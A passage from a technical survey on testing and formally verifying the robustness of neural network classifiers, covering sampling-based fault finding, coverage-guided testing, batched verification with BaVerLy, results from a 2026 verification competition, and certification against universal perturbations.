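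The same method also found faults in two much larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each run used 2,000 correctly classified photographs and lasted two hours. The method found 1,310 faults of 132 kinds in ResNet50 at radius 4, and 909 faults of 194 kinds in Inception-V3 at radius 15. In one fault, ResNet50 classified a slightly altered photograph of a tractor as a custard apple. The runs show that sampling is practical for networks of this size, but they don't show which network is more robust, because the tests used different radii. If both networks use the same pixel scale, Inception-V3's radius allows a typical change per pixel value almost three times as large, even after accounting for its larger images.

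Downing and Bultan also tested a network that recognises 58 types of Chinese street sign with 98.08% accuracy. In two hours at radius 5, they found 390 points around images of the exclamation-mark sign that the network classified as a pedestrian crossing. Here the confusion matrix is more useful than the total number of errors, because it shows developers which signs the network confuses.

### What a fault count shows about the network

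One fault refutes the joint claim, so all of these networks fail it for their reference sets and radii. The remaining faults matter only for measuring how robust each network is. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) argues that this measurement is needed because a yes-or-no verdict cannot distinguish a network that misclassifies a small part of a neighbourhood from one that misclassifies most of it. The paper defines the level of robustness around an input as the share of points in its neighbourhood that the network classifies correctly.

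MuL2's fault count doesn't measure that share. The count depends on how many points the computer tests in the fixed two hours, a number the 2025 paper does not report. Even the proportion of clamped points that are faults would not estimate the share, because clamped points are not a uniform sample.

LeNet1 had 19.5 times as many faults as LeNet5 at the same radius and around the same images, and Downing and Bultan conclude that LeNet5 is more robust. They also write that they chose the radii so that around 2% of the points would be faults. That can be true of both LeNets only if the LeNet5 run tested about a twentieth as many points. Both networks are small, so a difference in speed is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could reverse a closer result. Dividing the faults by the number of points tested would correct for speed. The gap also depends on the radius. In the 20-minute runs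 at radius 11, LeNet1 had only 1.3 times as many reported faults.

The total also doesn't measure how many of the 1,000 inputs have a fault nearby. MuL2 can return to the same input repeatedly, so a few fragile inputs could account for most of the total. The fault coverage gives a weak lower limit on the number of inputs with a fault nearby. The points around one input can fall into at most nine wrong classes, so 56 kinds of fault must come from at least seven inputs. The limit is two inputs for LeNet5 and four for ResNet20. The true numbers may be far higher, but the published figures are also consistent with a network that is robust around 990 of the 1,000 inputs.

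A random search that finds no faults may have missed them, as Downing and Bultan note in their 2023 paper. This is a serious problem in high dimensions, where faults can be close to an input and still almost impossible to hit at random. Suppose an MNIST image lies at L2 distance 1 from a flat class boundary, and the search radius is 4. An attack that moves straight toward the boundary reaches it after a quarter of the permitted distance. A random point at distance 4 from the image reaches the boundary only if the cosine of the angle between its direction and the shortest route is at least 1/4. This threshold is seven times the typical size of such a cosine in 784 dimensions, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, fewer than one in a trillion random draws would meet it.

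Experiments with directed attacks support the same conclusion. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 networks of the ResNet family with a single step that shifts every pixel value by 0.01 to 0.03 in whichever direction raises the error. The attack succeeded 65% of the time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for this attack, these steps are about 1.4 to 4.2 times as long as Downing and Bultan's radius for ResNet20, where only around 2% of random points were faults. The comparison is rough because the networks and distances differ, but the gap between 65% and 2% is very large. A count of random faults is therefore more relevant to a network that will be exposed to random noise than to one that will be attacked.

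### Comparisons with three other tools

Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with a directed attack, *DeepRover* (2023), which also needs only the network's outputs and aims to find adversarial examples in few runs of the network. DeepRover normally starts with a set of inputs and drops each one once it finds a fault there. For the comparison, they ran it in a loop on ResNet50. The loop picked one of 2,000 inputs at random, attacked it within an L2 radius of 4, recorded either one fault or, after a set number of attempts, a failure, and then picked again. In two hours, MuL2 found more faults, and more kinds of fault, than DeepRover, whatever the limit on attempts.

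The test favored MuL2, which can collect many faults from one fragile input, whereas DeepRover has to start a new search for each one. Downing and Bultan changed the procedure because one fault per input does not show which kinds of fault are common. But DeepRover's normal output would have shown how many of the 2,000 inputs have a fault at all, which MuL2's totals leave out. DeepRover's directed attack might well have done better on that measure.

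The other two tools use the network's internal activity to choose tests. They try to raise neuron coverage, which is the share of the network's neurons (computing units) that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. If 90 of 100 neurons each pass the threshold on at least one input, the coverage is 90%. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers check that their tests have run every part of a program.

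*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced DeepConcolic, which alternates between running the network on actual inputs and analysing its calculations symbolically to find an input that would reach a neuron not yet covered. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) notes that such tests, like those of conventional software, improve confidence in a network but guarantee nothing. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), this family of methods still concentrates on neuron activation, which captures a network's behaviour only superficially.

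In ten hours, MuL2 found more faults than DeepConcolic on the same MNIST network and 100 inputs. Downing and Bultan used an L2 radius of 3 for MuL2 and an L-infinity radius of 3 for DeepConcolic, and they point out that the first region lies inside the second, so MuL2 had less space to search. But the two tools count different things as faults. DeepConcolic reports any two images that lie within the radius of each other and receive different classes, even if neither is close to one of the 100 inputs. Many such pairs may lie on either side of a correct class boundary, as Downing and Bultan acknowledge. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity radius of 3 also excludes nothing, because no two images can differ by more than 1 at any pixel. The comparison therefore shows little beyond the fact that MuL2 finds its own kind of fault quickly.

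*DeepHunter* (2018) is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters its test inputs and uses feedback from each run to choose which to alter next. It alters images by transforming them and uses one of six coverage measures as feedback. Downing and Bultan ran it on LeNet5 with ten images from DeepHunter's own experiments and the settings that had worked best there. DeepHunter found new kinds of fault rapidly for about five minutes and then levelled off, while MuL2 kept finding more. MuL2 had lower fault coverage than DeepHunter at a radius of 9 but higher coverage at 9.5, and its fault count overtook DeepHunter's at 11.

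The outcome therefore depends on the radius, which the tester can raise. At a radius of 9.5, the typical change per pixel is about 0.34, compared with 0.14 at the radius of 4 used in the main tests. Downing and Bultan include a few of the resulting images to show that people can still recognise the digits, but a few examples cannot establish this for all the faults counted. DeepHunter's transformations also produce images that lie outside any small L2 ball, so each tool can find faults that the other cannot. MuL2 has the practical advantage of needing no image transformations and working on any classifier with numerical inputs.

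### Neuron coverage and robustness

DeepConcolic and DeepHunter both rely on the assumption that tests with high neuron coverage are good tests. Dong and colleagues examined a related assumption, that a network with high coverage is more likely to be robust. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, for a total of 100 networks including the originals. For every network, they measured several kinds of coverage on the original test set and estimated robustness using the CLEVER score and the global Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score approximates how far an input can move before a fault becomes possible, so a higher score means a more robust network. The global Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change anywhere.

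They then calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time. It is +1 if the network with the higher coverage always has the higher score, −1 if it always has the lower score, and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that, ignoring ties, the network with the higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 64% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Only one of the more refined kinds of coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

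Retraining on tests that raised coverage did not reliably help either. Dong and colleagues found no positive correlation between gains in any kind of coverage and gains in robustness. They suggest coverage may be too easy to achieve, since earlier work had reached high neuron coverage with only a few inputs. They also point out that fixing a bug improves ordinary software, but retraining may not make a network more robust, because the retrained network can be rather different from the original.

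This is good evidence against using neuron coverage to rank networks, but less direct evidence about choosing tests. The first comparison varied the network and used one fixed test set per dataset, so it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage reveals more faults in a single network. The correlations also varied with network design, and the GoogLeNet family often had the opposite pattern to the others.

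Fault coverage counts only cells that contain a wrong answer. This avoids the main weakness of neuron coverage, which can be 100% when a network has no known faults and low when it has thousands. But neither indicates how much the tests have missed, and low fault coverage may only mean that the run was short.

### Combinations of realistic changes over a whole test set

Random changes to separate pixels look like static, and a camera in use is more likely to meet blur or poor light, often both at once. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, test such combinations on a whole dataset. A tester chooses several types of change, each with severity levels from 0 (no change) to 5. A setting σ fixes one level for each type, for example blur at 2, contrast at 4 and scale at 2. The robustness score of a setting is the share of images in the dataset D that the network still classifies correctly:

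score(σ) = (number of images in D that the network classifies correctly after the changes in σ) / (number of images in D)

The dataset includes images that the network gets wrong even without any change, so the score with every level at 0 is the network's ordinary accuracy.

Three types of change with six levels each make 216 settings. One has no change, 15 have one type of change, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs only the 91 settings with at most two types of change and predicts the other 125. To make the predictions, it trains a random forest, a standard statistical model built from many decision trees, on the 91 results. If the changes acted independently, the scores for separate changes could be multiplied instead, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a prediction of 0.504 for all three together, but changes often interact.

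Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against full runs on five tasks, four with images and one with pairs of questions from a website. Across all 216 settings, including those the model had trained on, more than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones. If all the larger errors fell among the 125 new settings, up to about one in six of those could be off by more than 0.1. In the hardest region, where all three changes have severity 3 or more, the average predicted score was off by at most 0.109. On MNIST, the method ran the network about 600,000 times instead of 2.16 million, partly because TestifAI stops testing a setting once its score has settled.

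Unlike a MuL2 run, a TestifAI score shows how accurate the network is on these images under one stated kind of damage. Because the score is a proportion, two networks can be compared fairly. But TestifAI tests only one altered version of each image in each setting and does not search the surrounding neighbourhood. Arif and colleagues state that the method does not apply to attacks guided by the network's error, because these have no natural severity levels.

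Some combinations damage an image so badly that a wrong answer means little. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for settings that lower the network's performance a lot while changing the inputs as little as possible. No single setting is best on both counts, so the search aims for the best compromises, where no other setting does better on one count without doing worse on the other. Four types of change give 1,296 settings. TESTNAV starts with a random selection of them, combines and modifies the most promising ones, and repeats.

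Arif and colleagues ran all 1,296 settings on four benchmarks for images, text and program code, so they knew in advance which settings were the best compromises. There were 12 to 30 of these, depending on the benchmark and the measure of similarity to the original. Many combined two or more types of change, so testing one type at a time would have missed them. TESTNAV had to try 36% to 89% of the settings to find all the best compromises, so it sometimes saved little. Averaged over the whole search, it found them faster than all three simpler search methods in only three of eight comparisons.

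They also used measures of neuron coverage to guide the search on 10,000 small photographs. Plain neuron coverage and most of its variants found fewer of the best compromises than TESTNAV did. One variant divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. It found 90% of the best compromises under one measure of similarity and 99.3% under another, while TESTNAV found 99.3% under both.

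## Proving many neighbourhoods robust with shared computation

Sampling can find faults, but only a proof can show that a neighbourhood has none, and proofs are slow. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen ran a complete verifier on sets of 100 MNIST images, one image at a time, for a convolutional network with 5,704 ReLU units. Each set took 27 to 36 hours. At that rate, the 10,000-image MNIST test set would take about four months. Much of this work is repetitive, because the network performs similar calculations on images of the same digit. Several methods therefore try to do the common part only once.

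### What makes a proof expensive

The verifier in those runs was MIPVerify, the program that Tjeng and colleagues built around a standard optimisation solver. It works through the network layer by layer. For each ReLU unit, which turns a weighted sum s into an output z, the verifier first computes a lower bound L and an upper bound U on s over the whole neighbourhood. If s cannot change sign between these bounds, z is either s or 0 throughout. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the verifier adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

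z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ U·a,  z ≤ s − L·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s gives z = s. When a = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0. Each undecided unit can therefore double the solver's work, because the solver may have to try both values of a. Finding the bounds also takes time, because the verifier solves up to two optimisation problems per unit.

A larger radius widens the range of s and leaves more units undecided. On a smaller convolutional network, MIPVerify took about 2 hours for 100 images at an L-infinity radius of 0.05, and nearly 28 hours for a different set of 100 images at a radius of 0.1.

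The amount of computation also depends on how the network is built, even when its outputs are the same. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. Ladner and colleagues report that the two leading tools solved all 120 of these problems, while the third-place tool solved 94. The rewriting cannot create or remove a fault, so a slow proof doesn't show that a network is fragile.

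### Why one large region around several inputs fails

The simplest way to share work is to prove that the network gives the same class to a whole region containing several neighbourhoods, but this usually fails even when the inputs belong to the same class. It cannot work for inputs of different classes, because an accurate network classifies them differently.

For example, two images of the same class might have two pixels each, with values (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With an L-infinity radius of 0.1, each neighbourhood is a square with sides of 0.2. The smallest box around both squares runs from 0.1 to 0.9 in each pixel, and 87.5% of its area lies outside them. The box includes the almost black image (0.1, 0.1), which may well belong to another class. If the network classifies it that way, the proof for the box fails, even though the image is in neither neighbourhood.

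The box also makes the calculation harder. Suppose a unit receives the sum s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7. Over either square, s runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the unit is always on. Over the box, s runs from −0.5 to 1.1, so the unit can be on or off.

Real images are far apart compared with the radii used, so a box around them adds much irrelevant space. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen tested a simplified version of their method that used such a box on 100 images of the digit 0 at radius 0.05. In ten hours, it processed about 75 images and proved at most two of them robust. The full method settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.36 hours and proved 95 robust. The comparison overstates the harm from the box, because the simplified version also could not recheck single images after a batch failed.

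### How BaVerLy checks a batch

The full method, BaVerLy, merges the checks at a middle layer of the network. Images of the same class tend to produce more similar values there than at the input, because each layer discards some of the detail that doesn't matter for the class. BaVerLy takes a set of inputs with the same label and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the network on every input and sets aside those that the network misclassifies. For the others, it records which ReLU units are on and which are off. This record is the input's activation pattern.
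2. It arranges the inputs in a tree according to how many units differ between their patterns, so that inputs with similar patterns are close together. A unit that is on for one input and off for another must be undecided if the two are merged, so the number of differences indicates how much harder merging will make the proof.
3. It chooses a batch size and takes a group of similar inputs from the tree.
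4. For each input in the batch, it separately computes the range of every unit up to the chosen middle layer. These ranges form a box that contains everything the neighbourhood can produce at that layer.
5. It asks the solver whether any point in any of these boxes leads to a wrong class in the remaining layers. If the answer is no, every input in the batch is robust.
6. If the solver finds such a point, BaVerLy identifies the input whose box contains it. It checks that input alone through the whole network, removes it from the batch, and asks the solver about the rest.

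In step 5, the solver has to consider the separate boxes without filling the space between them. BaVerLy gives each input j a variable Iⱼ, which must be 0 or 1, and requires these variables to add up to 1, so that the solver selects exactly one input. For a unit z in the middle layer, let lⱼ and uⱼ be the ends of the range for input j, and let M be the largest of all the upper ends. The constraints for every input j are:

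z ≥ lⱼ·Iⱼ,  z ≤ uⱼ·Iⱼ + M·(1 − Iⱼ)

For the selected input, the constraints become lⱼ ≤ z ≤ uⱼ. For the others, they become 0 ≤ z ≤ M, which excludes nothing because a ReLU unit's output is never negative. All units in the layer share the same variables Iⱼ, so the solver cannot combine one input's range for one unit with another input's range for a different unit.

### A batch of three with one suspect

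Suppose the middle layer has just two units, z₁ and z₂, and the network outputs z₁ as the score for class A and z₂ as the score for class B. Three images of class A have these ranges:

| Image | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Smallest possible z₁ − z₂ in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3.5 | −0.5 |

The solver looks for a point where class B scores at least as high as class A. It finds z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 3.5, with I₃ = 1, so the network may not be robust around image 3.

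The point may not correspond to any real input, because the box treats the two units as independent when both depend on the same pixels. Suppose they always rise together within the neighbourhood of image 3, with z₁ = 3 + t and z₂ = 2 + 1.5t for some t between 0 and 1. The margin is then 1 − 0.5t, which is never below 0.5. The separate check follows the calculation from the pixels, so it finds no fault, and image 3 is robust. If the check had found a fault, image 3 would have been non-robust, but the next step would have been the same.

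BaVerLy now sets I₃ to 0 and runs the solver again. The solver finds no counterexample in the boxes of images 1 and 2, which proves both robust. A single box around those two would have allowed z₁ = 2 together with z₂ = 3, which would have made the proof fail.

The separate check makes BaVerLy complete, because no image remains a suspect. In the experiments on images of the digit 3, at least half of the suspects were non-robust. The network's two highest scores also tended to be close together on suspect images.

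### Learning the batch size

Small batches share little computation, but in large batches the bounds in the later layers must hold for many inputs at once, which leaves more units undecided. The best batch size changes during a run because BaVerLy can form large groups of similar inputs early on, while the inputs left for later are more unusual.

BaVerLy measures the speed of each batch as the number of inputs proved robust together divided by the time spent on the batch, excluding time spent on separate checks. If it proved two images in the three-image batch together in 10 seconds, the speed would be 0.2 images per second. For each batch size, BaVerLy keeps a bell curve of the speeds so far. Before the next batch, it draws a random speed from every curve and picks a size according to the draws, with some preference for sizes whose speed varies little. This is called Thompson sampling. A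 rarely tried size has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again, while a reliably slow one seldom is.

In tests on three MNIST networks, BaVerLy was 1.5 to 4.5 times as fast when it learned the size as when it chose the size at random. Those tests used a radius of only 0.00001, so they show how well the method organises the computation but give little evidence about useful guarantees. The similarity measure mattered less. Grouping by activation pattern was about 1.13 times as fast as grouping by two standard measures of how alike images look.

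### How much time BaVerLy saves

In the main experiment, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen took the first 100 test images from each of four classes and checked each set with both programs. They had trained all five networks on adversarial examples. The table gives each network's totals over the four sets, and the last column gives the lowest and highest speed-up among those sets.

| Network | ReLU units | L-infinity radius | Robust, out of correctly classified | One by one, hours | BaVerLy, hours | Speed-up per set |
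|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvMed | 5,704 | 0.03 | 390 of 395 | 118.3 | 41.9 | 2.6 to 3.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.05 | 349 of 378 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 349 of 381 | 57.2 | 22.6 | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 349 of 383 | 74.8 | 32.5 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | 7,144 | 0.001 | 168 of 173 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 to 2.4 |

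The average speed-up of 2.3 mentioned earlier is over these 20 sets, and the largest, 4.1, was on images of the digit 1. Both programs proved the same number of inputs robust in every set, as two complete verifiers should, so a verdict means the same thing whether or not the work is shared.

The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks. The network classifies only 48% of images correctly, and the neighbourhoods have a radius of only 0.001. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a neighbourhood this small contains no other image that such a file could hold.

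Sets that mix all ten digits gain less, because BaVerLy has to split them by class first. On the first 100 test images of each dataset, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.6. Fragile networks should also gain less, because every suspect needs its own full check, and the joint step saves little time if most inputs in a batch are suspects.

### Reusing proofs for later inputs

BaVerLy needs all its inputs at the start. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inputs that arrive later. The method prepares templates, which are regions at a middle layer, usually boxes. For each template, a verifier proves in advance that the remaining layers give the right class everywhere inside it. Templates can be chosen in any way, as long as these proofs are correct. When a new neighbourhood arrives, the verifier computes a box that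 contains all the values the neighbourhood can produce at that layer. If the box fits inside a template, the neighbourhood is robust and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues through them as usual.

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speed-up. In a network of L layers, with templates after layer k, a share ρ of the new checks fits inside a template and skips L − k layers. If every layer takes equally long, and c is the cost of making and searching the templates as a fraction of the original time, the formula amounts to:

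speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L)

For a seven-layer network with templates after the second layer, a match rate of 60% and an overhead of 5%, the verifier runs about 1.6 times as fast. If only 5% of the checks match, the overhead makes the verifier slightly slower than it would be without templates.

A high match rate often cannot be achieved, again because of undecided units. Any unit that is undecided in a check must also be undecided in every template that covers that check. If different checks leave different units undecided, a template that covers them all has too many undecided units for an incomplete verifier to prove it safe. Das and colleagues therefore measure how many units stay decided across a group of checks. Their program FastCert tries a small sample first and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. On checks in which an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily,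 it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also compared BaVerLy with shared certificates. On the ConvSmall network at radius 0.1, BaVerLy found that 69 of the 88 correctly classified images were robust. The incomplete method on which the certificates rely could prove only 56 of them robust, which left 32 images undecided, including the other 13 robust ones. The highest speed-up from the certificates was 1.21, against 2.6 for BaVerLy, but these figures don't show which program finishes first. Each speed-up is measured against that program's own baseline, and incomplete verifiers are usually much faster even without sharing. Preparing the templates takes several hours, which is worthwhile only if enough later checks can use them.

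### Parallel checks on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) can save time without relating the inputs to each other. It applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, which suits incomplete verifiers because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A program can put the bounds for 100 neighbourhoods into 100 rows of a table and send the whole table through the network in one pass. Because the rows never interact, similar images do not need to be grouped, and an unusual image cannot loosen the bounds for the others as it can in a BaVerLy batch.

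Complete verifiers use GPUs in a similar way, to work on many parts of a problem at the same time. They use a procedure called branch and bound. When the bound on the margin is too loose, the program picks an undecided unit and splits the problem in two, one part with the unit on and one with it off. Each part has tighter bounds. The program keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a fault.

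Combining fast bounds on a GPU with branch and bound is now the dominant approach. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition used it, as in the year before. Ten of the thirteen tools, including the top eight, ran on a machine with a GPU. Verification has become faster on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which DeepSafe's verifier often ran out of time after 12 hours. The competition uses 186 standard checks on these networks. When researchers first ran them, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

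The competition treats each neighbourhood as a separate problem with its own time limit, so it doesn't measure what a verifier could gain by relating different inputs. Ladner and colleagues list a batch mode only as an idea for the future. BaVerLy did not take part, and its developers measured its speed-up against MIPVerify, which runs on CPUs, so it is not yet known whether grouping similar inputs would still help a fast GPU verifier. The organisers did introduce a new format that lets one problem refer to several runs of the same network, which is needed for proofs about a perturbation shared by several inputs.

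### When time runs out

Even the fastest tools leave some neighbourhoods undecided. In the runs on six image classifiers described earlier, α,β-CROWN used about 35 days of computing time on checks it did not finish.

The competition took 60 problems from these runs, including 18 that had timed out, and allowed an average of six minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, proving robustness in 27 and finding faults in 11. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then an incomplete verifier, also found 11 faults but proved nothing. The pattern was the same on two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where both tools found 33 faults. On these networks, faults are easy to find, and the extra computing time goes into proofs.

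If a good attack fails in an undecided neighbourhood, it is often reasonable to conclude that the neighbourhood is probably robust, but another set of problems, SoundnessBench, shows the risk. It consists of 60 problems on two networks, with faults deliberately hidden so that attacks such as PGD rarely find them. SuperSimple found none of these faults, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary training may not hide faults so well, but anyone who reports the share of robust inputs should still list timeouts separately rather than count them as robust or non-robust.

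### When the verdict is wrong

SoundnessBench also tests the verifiers, because a tool that reports a proof where the designers have hidden a fault must be wrong. A second test, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into small networks. Each network has a fault exactly when some combination of true and false values satisfies its formula, and the designer knows in advance whether one does. The test includes 50 formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that can't.

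| Tool (overall place) | SAT ReLU: correct of 100 | SAT ReLU: penalised | SoundnessBench: correct of 60 | SoundnessBench: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck (2) | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3) | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| CORA (6) | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9) | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The organisers count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so these penalties are not all false proofs. The developer of Agate, the tool with 955 penalties, found a late bug that had spoiled its counterexamples. The team behind α,β-CROWN also designed SoundnessBench, so other teams' results on it are more independent than α,β-CROWN's.

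A tool's perfect score on one test is weak evidence that it will do well on another. NeuralSAT solved all 100 logical puzzles but received 86 penalties on 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences. Vibecheck, whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, received no penalties in the main part of the competition.

Penalties expose a false proof only if somebody finds the fault that the proof missed. One set of problems used two small vision transformers, a more recent type of network, at a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The tool ACT reported that all 200 neighbourhoods were robust. The next highest total was 123, from α,β-CROWN. ACT came tenth overall, settled only 49 of the 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 networks, and received ten penalties elsewhere. It may have an unusually good method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be invalid. The results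 do not show which, because the designers had removed almost all images with known faults before the competition. All 200 neighbourhoods could be robust even if the proofs are wrong.

Some tools report robustness without proving it. SobolBox, which came twelfth, samples the neighbourhood and estimates the output range from the samples. Its developer describes its verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, yet they earn the same points as proofs. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. An analyst who combines verdicts from several tools needs to know which method produced each one.

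### The network in the proof and the network in use

A correct proof may not hold for the network that people run, because of rounding. The effect of rounding depends on the software, the processor and the order of the operations.

The competition's organisers faced this problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a neighbourhood robust while another received credit for a fault just outside it. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the neighbourhood, and the organisers run the network on it using one fixed version of standard software. If the outputs show a fault only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise.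 It makes the competition repeatable, but the same point may get a different class on another system.

A large margin between the correct class and the others removes most of the rounding problem. If a proof shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.01 everywhere in the neighbourhood, and rounding can shift that lead by at most 0.001, the network in use is robust there too. A verdict of "robust" alone shows only that the lead is above zero, not how large it is. A verifier can also include rounding in its own calculation, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors.

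### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems on it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. The problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. These results show that a verifier can handle a network this large, but results on 18 selected problems don't give a robustness figure for a test set.

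The evidence is broader for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Given about 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems on the two CIFAR-100 networks and 177 of 200 on a TinyImageNet network. These problems excluded the images that were easiest to prove, so the share settled over a whole test set should be higher.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, less than a thousandth of VGG-16's, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of the problems on them. Their designers kept them small because transformers contain more complicated non-linear steps than ReLU units and are harder to bound. The comparison with VGG-16 is rough, because the transformer problems also excluded the easiest images.

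## When one perturbation is applied to every input

The proofs described so far cover the worst perturbation for each input. Some threats are more limited. A faulty sensor may add the same error to every image, and an attacker may have to choose one pattern before seeing any of the images. Robustness to these threats depends on how many inputs a single perturbation can make the network get wrong. Checking each input separately often overestimates that number.

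### Worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, study the smallest share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly when the same perturbation changes them all. For n labelled inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a radius r, this worst-case accuracy is:

min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (number of inputs i for which the network classifies xᵢ + δ correctly) / n

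The minimum is taken over the whole count, so the same δ must apply to all n inputs. Separate checks instead find the worst δ for each input and then count the inputs that survive. That count is only a lower bound on the number that survive the worst shared δ.

The joint robustness claim is the same whether the input or the perturbation is chosen first, because it requires the right class for every input under every perturbation. It therefore holds exactly when the worst-case accuracy on the reference set is 100%. The order matters once some inputs fail. Saying that each of these inputs has some perturbation that breaks it is weaker than saying that a single perturbation breaks them all, and checking each input separately can establish only the weaker statement.

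In the example on the line at r = 0.12, no single shift causes both 0.45 and 0.6 to be misclassified, so the classifier gets five of the six inputs right in the worst case. Checking each input separately guarantees only four. No classifier could guarantee all six at this radius, because the neighbourhoods of 0.45 and 0.6 overlap.

Separate verdicts are usually not enough to work out the worst case. Suppose the input 0.46 with label A replaces 0.6. At r = 0.12, four inputs are still robust and two are not. But a shift of 0.05 now breaks both 0.45 and 0.46, so the worst case falls to four of six inputs correct. In general, if m of n correctly classified inputs fail their separate checks, and m is at least 1, the worst shared perturbation leaves between n − m and n − 1 inputs correct. The verdicts determine the exact number only when m is 0 or 1.

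### Where shared perturbations come from

A single noise pattern that misleads a network on a large share of its inputs is usually called a universal adversarial perturbation, a name that comes from a 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, by Xu and Singh, argues that such patterns are often a more realistic threat than ones tailored to a single input, because many attackers cannot compute a new perturbation for each input in real time. Researchers have built physical versions, including stickers for a camera and music that interferes with a voice assistant's wake word. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, by Banerjee and Singh, gives an example without an attacker, in which a faulty input device distorts every input in the same way.

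Adding the same δ to every input exactly describes a sensor with a constant offset, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. It doesn't describe a dead pixel that always reports black, because the size of that change depends on the pixel's original value, from 0 for black to 1 for white.

A backdoor trigger is another kind of shared perturbation. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images so that the trained network gives a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Zeng and colleagues also apply their method to backdoors, but most triggers have a large L-infinity norm. The researchers acknowledge that the method gives only trivial guarantees for perturbations that large.

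### A proof for two inputs

To prove that no shared perturbation breaks two given inputs, a verifier has to keep track of the fact that both receive the same δ. It can do this with linear bounds. Suppose each input has only one rival class. For input i, an incomplete verifier computes a list of slopes aᵢ, one per pixel, and a constant bᵢ, such that the margin is at least aᵢ·δ + bᵢ for every permitted δ. It then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

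minimise t, subject to a₁·δ + b₁ ≤ t,  a₂·δ + b₂ ≤ t,  and every entry of δ between −r and r

The solver finds the δ that minimizes t, the larger of the two bounds. If the minimum is zero or more, at least one of the two margins is non-negative under every permitted δ. This means no permitted shared perturbation misclassifies both inputs, provided ties count as correct. A negative minimum is inconclusive.

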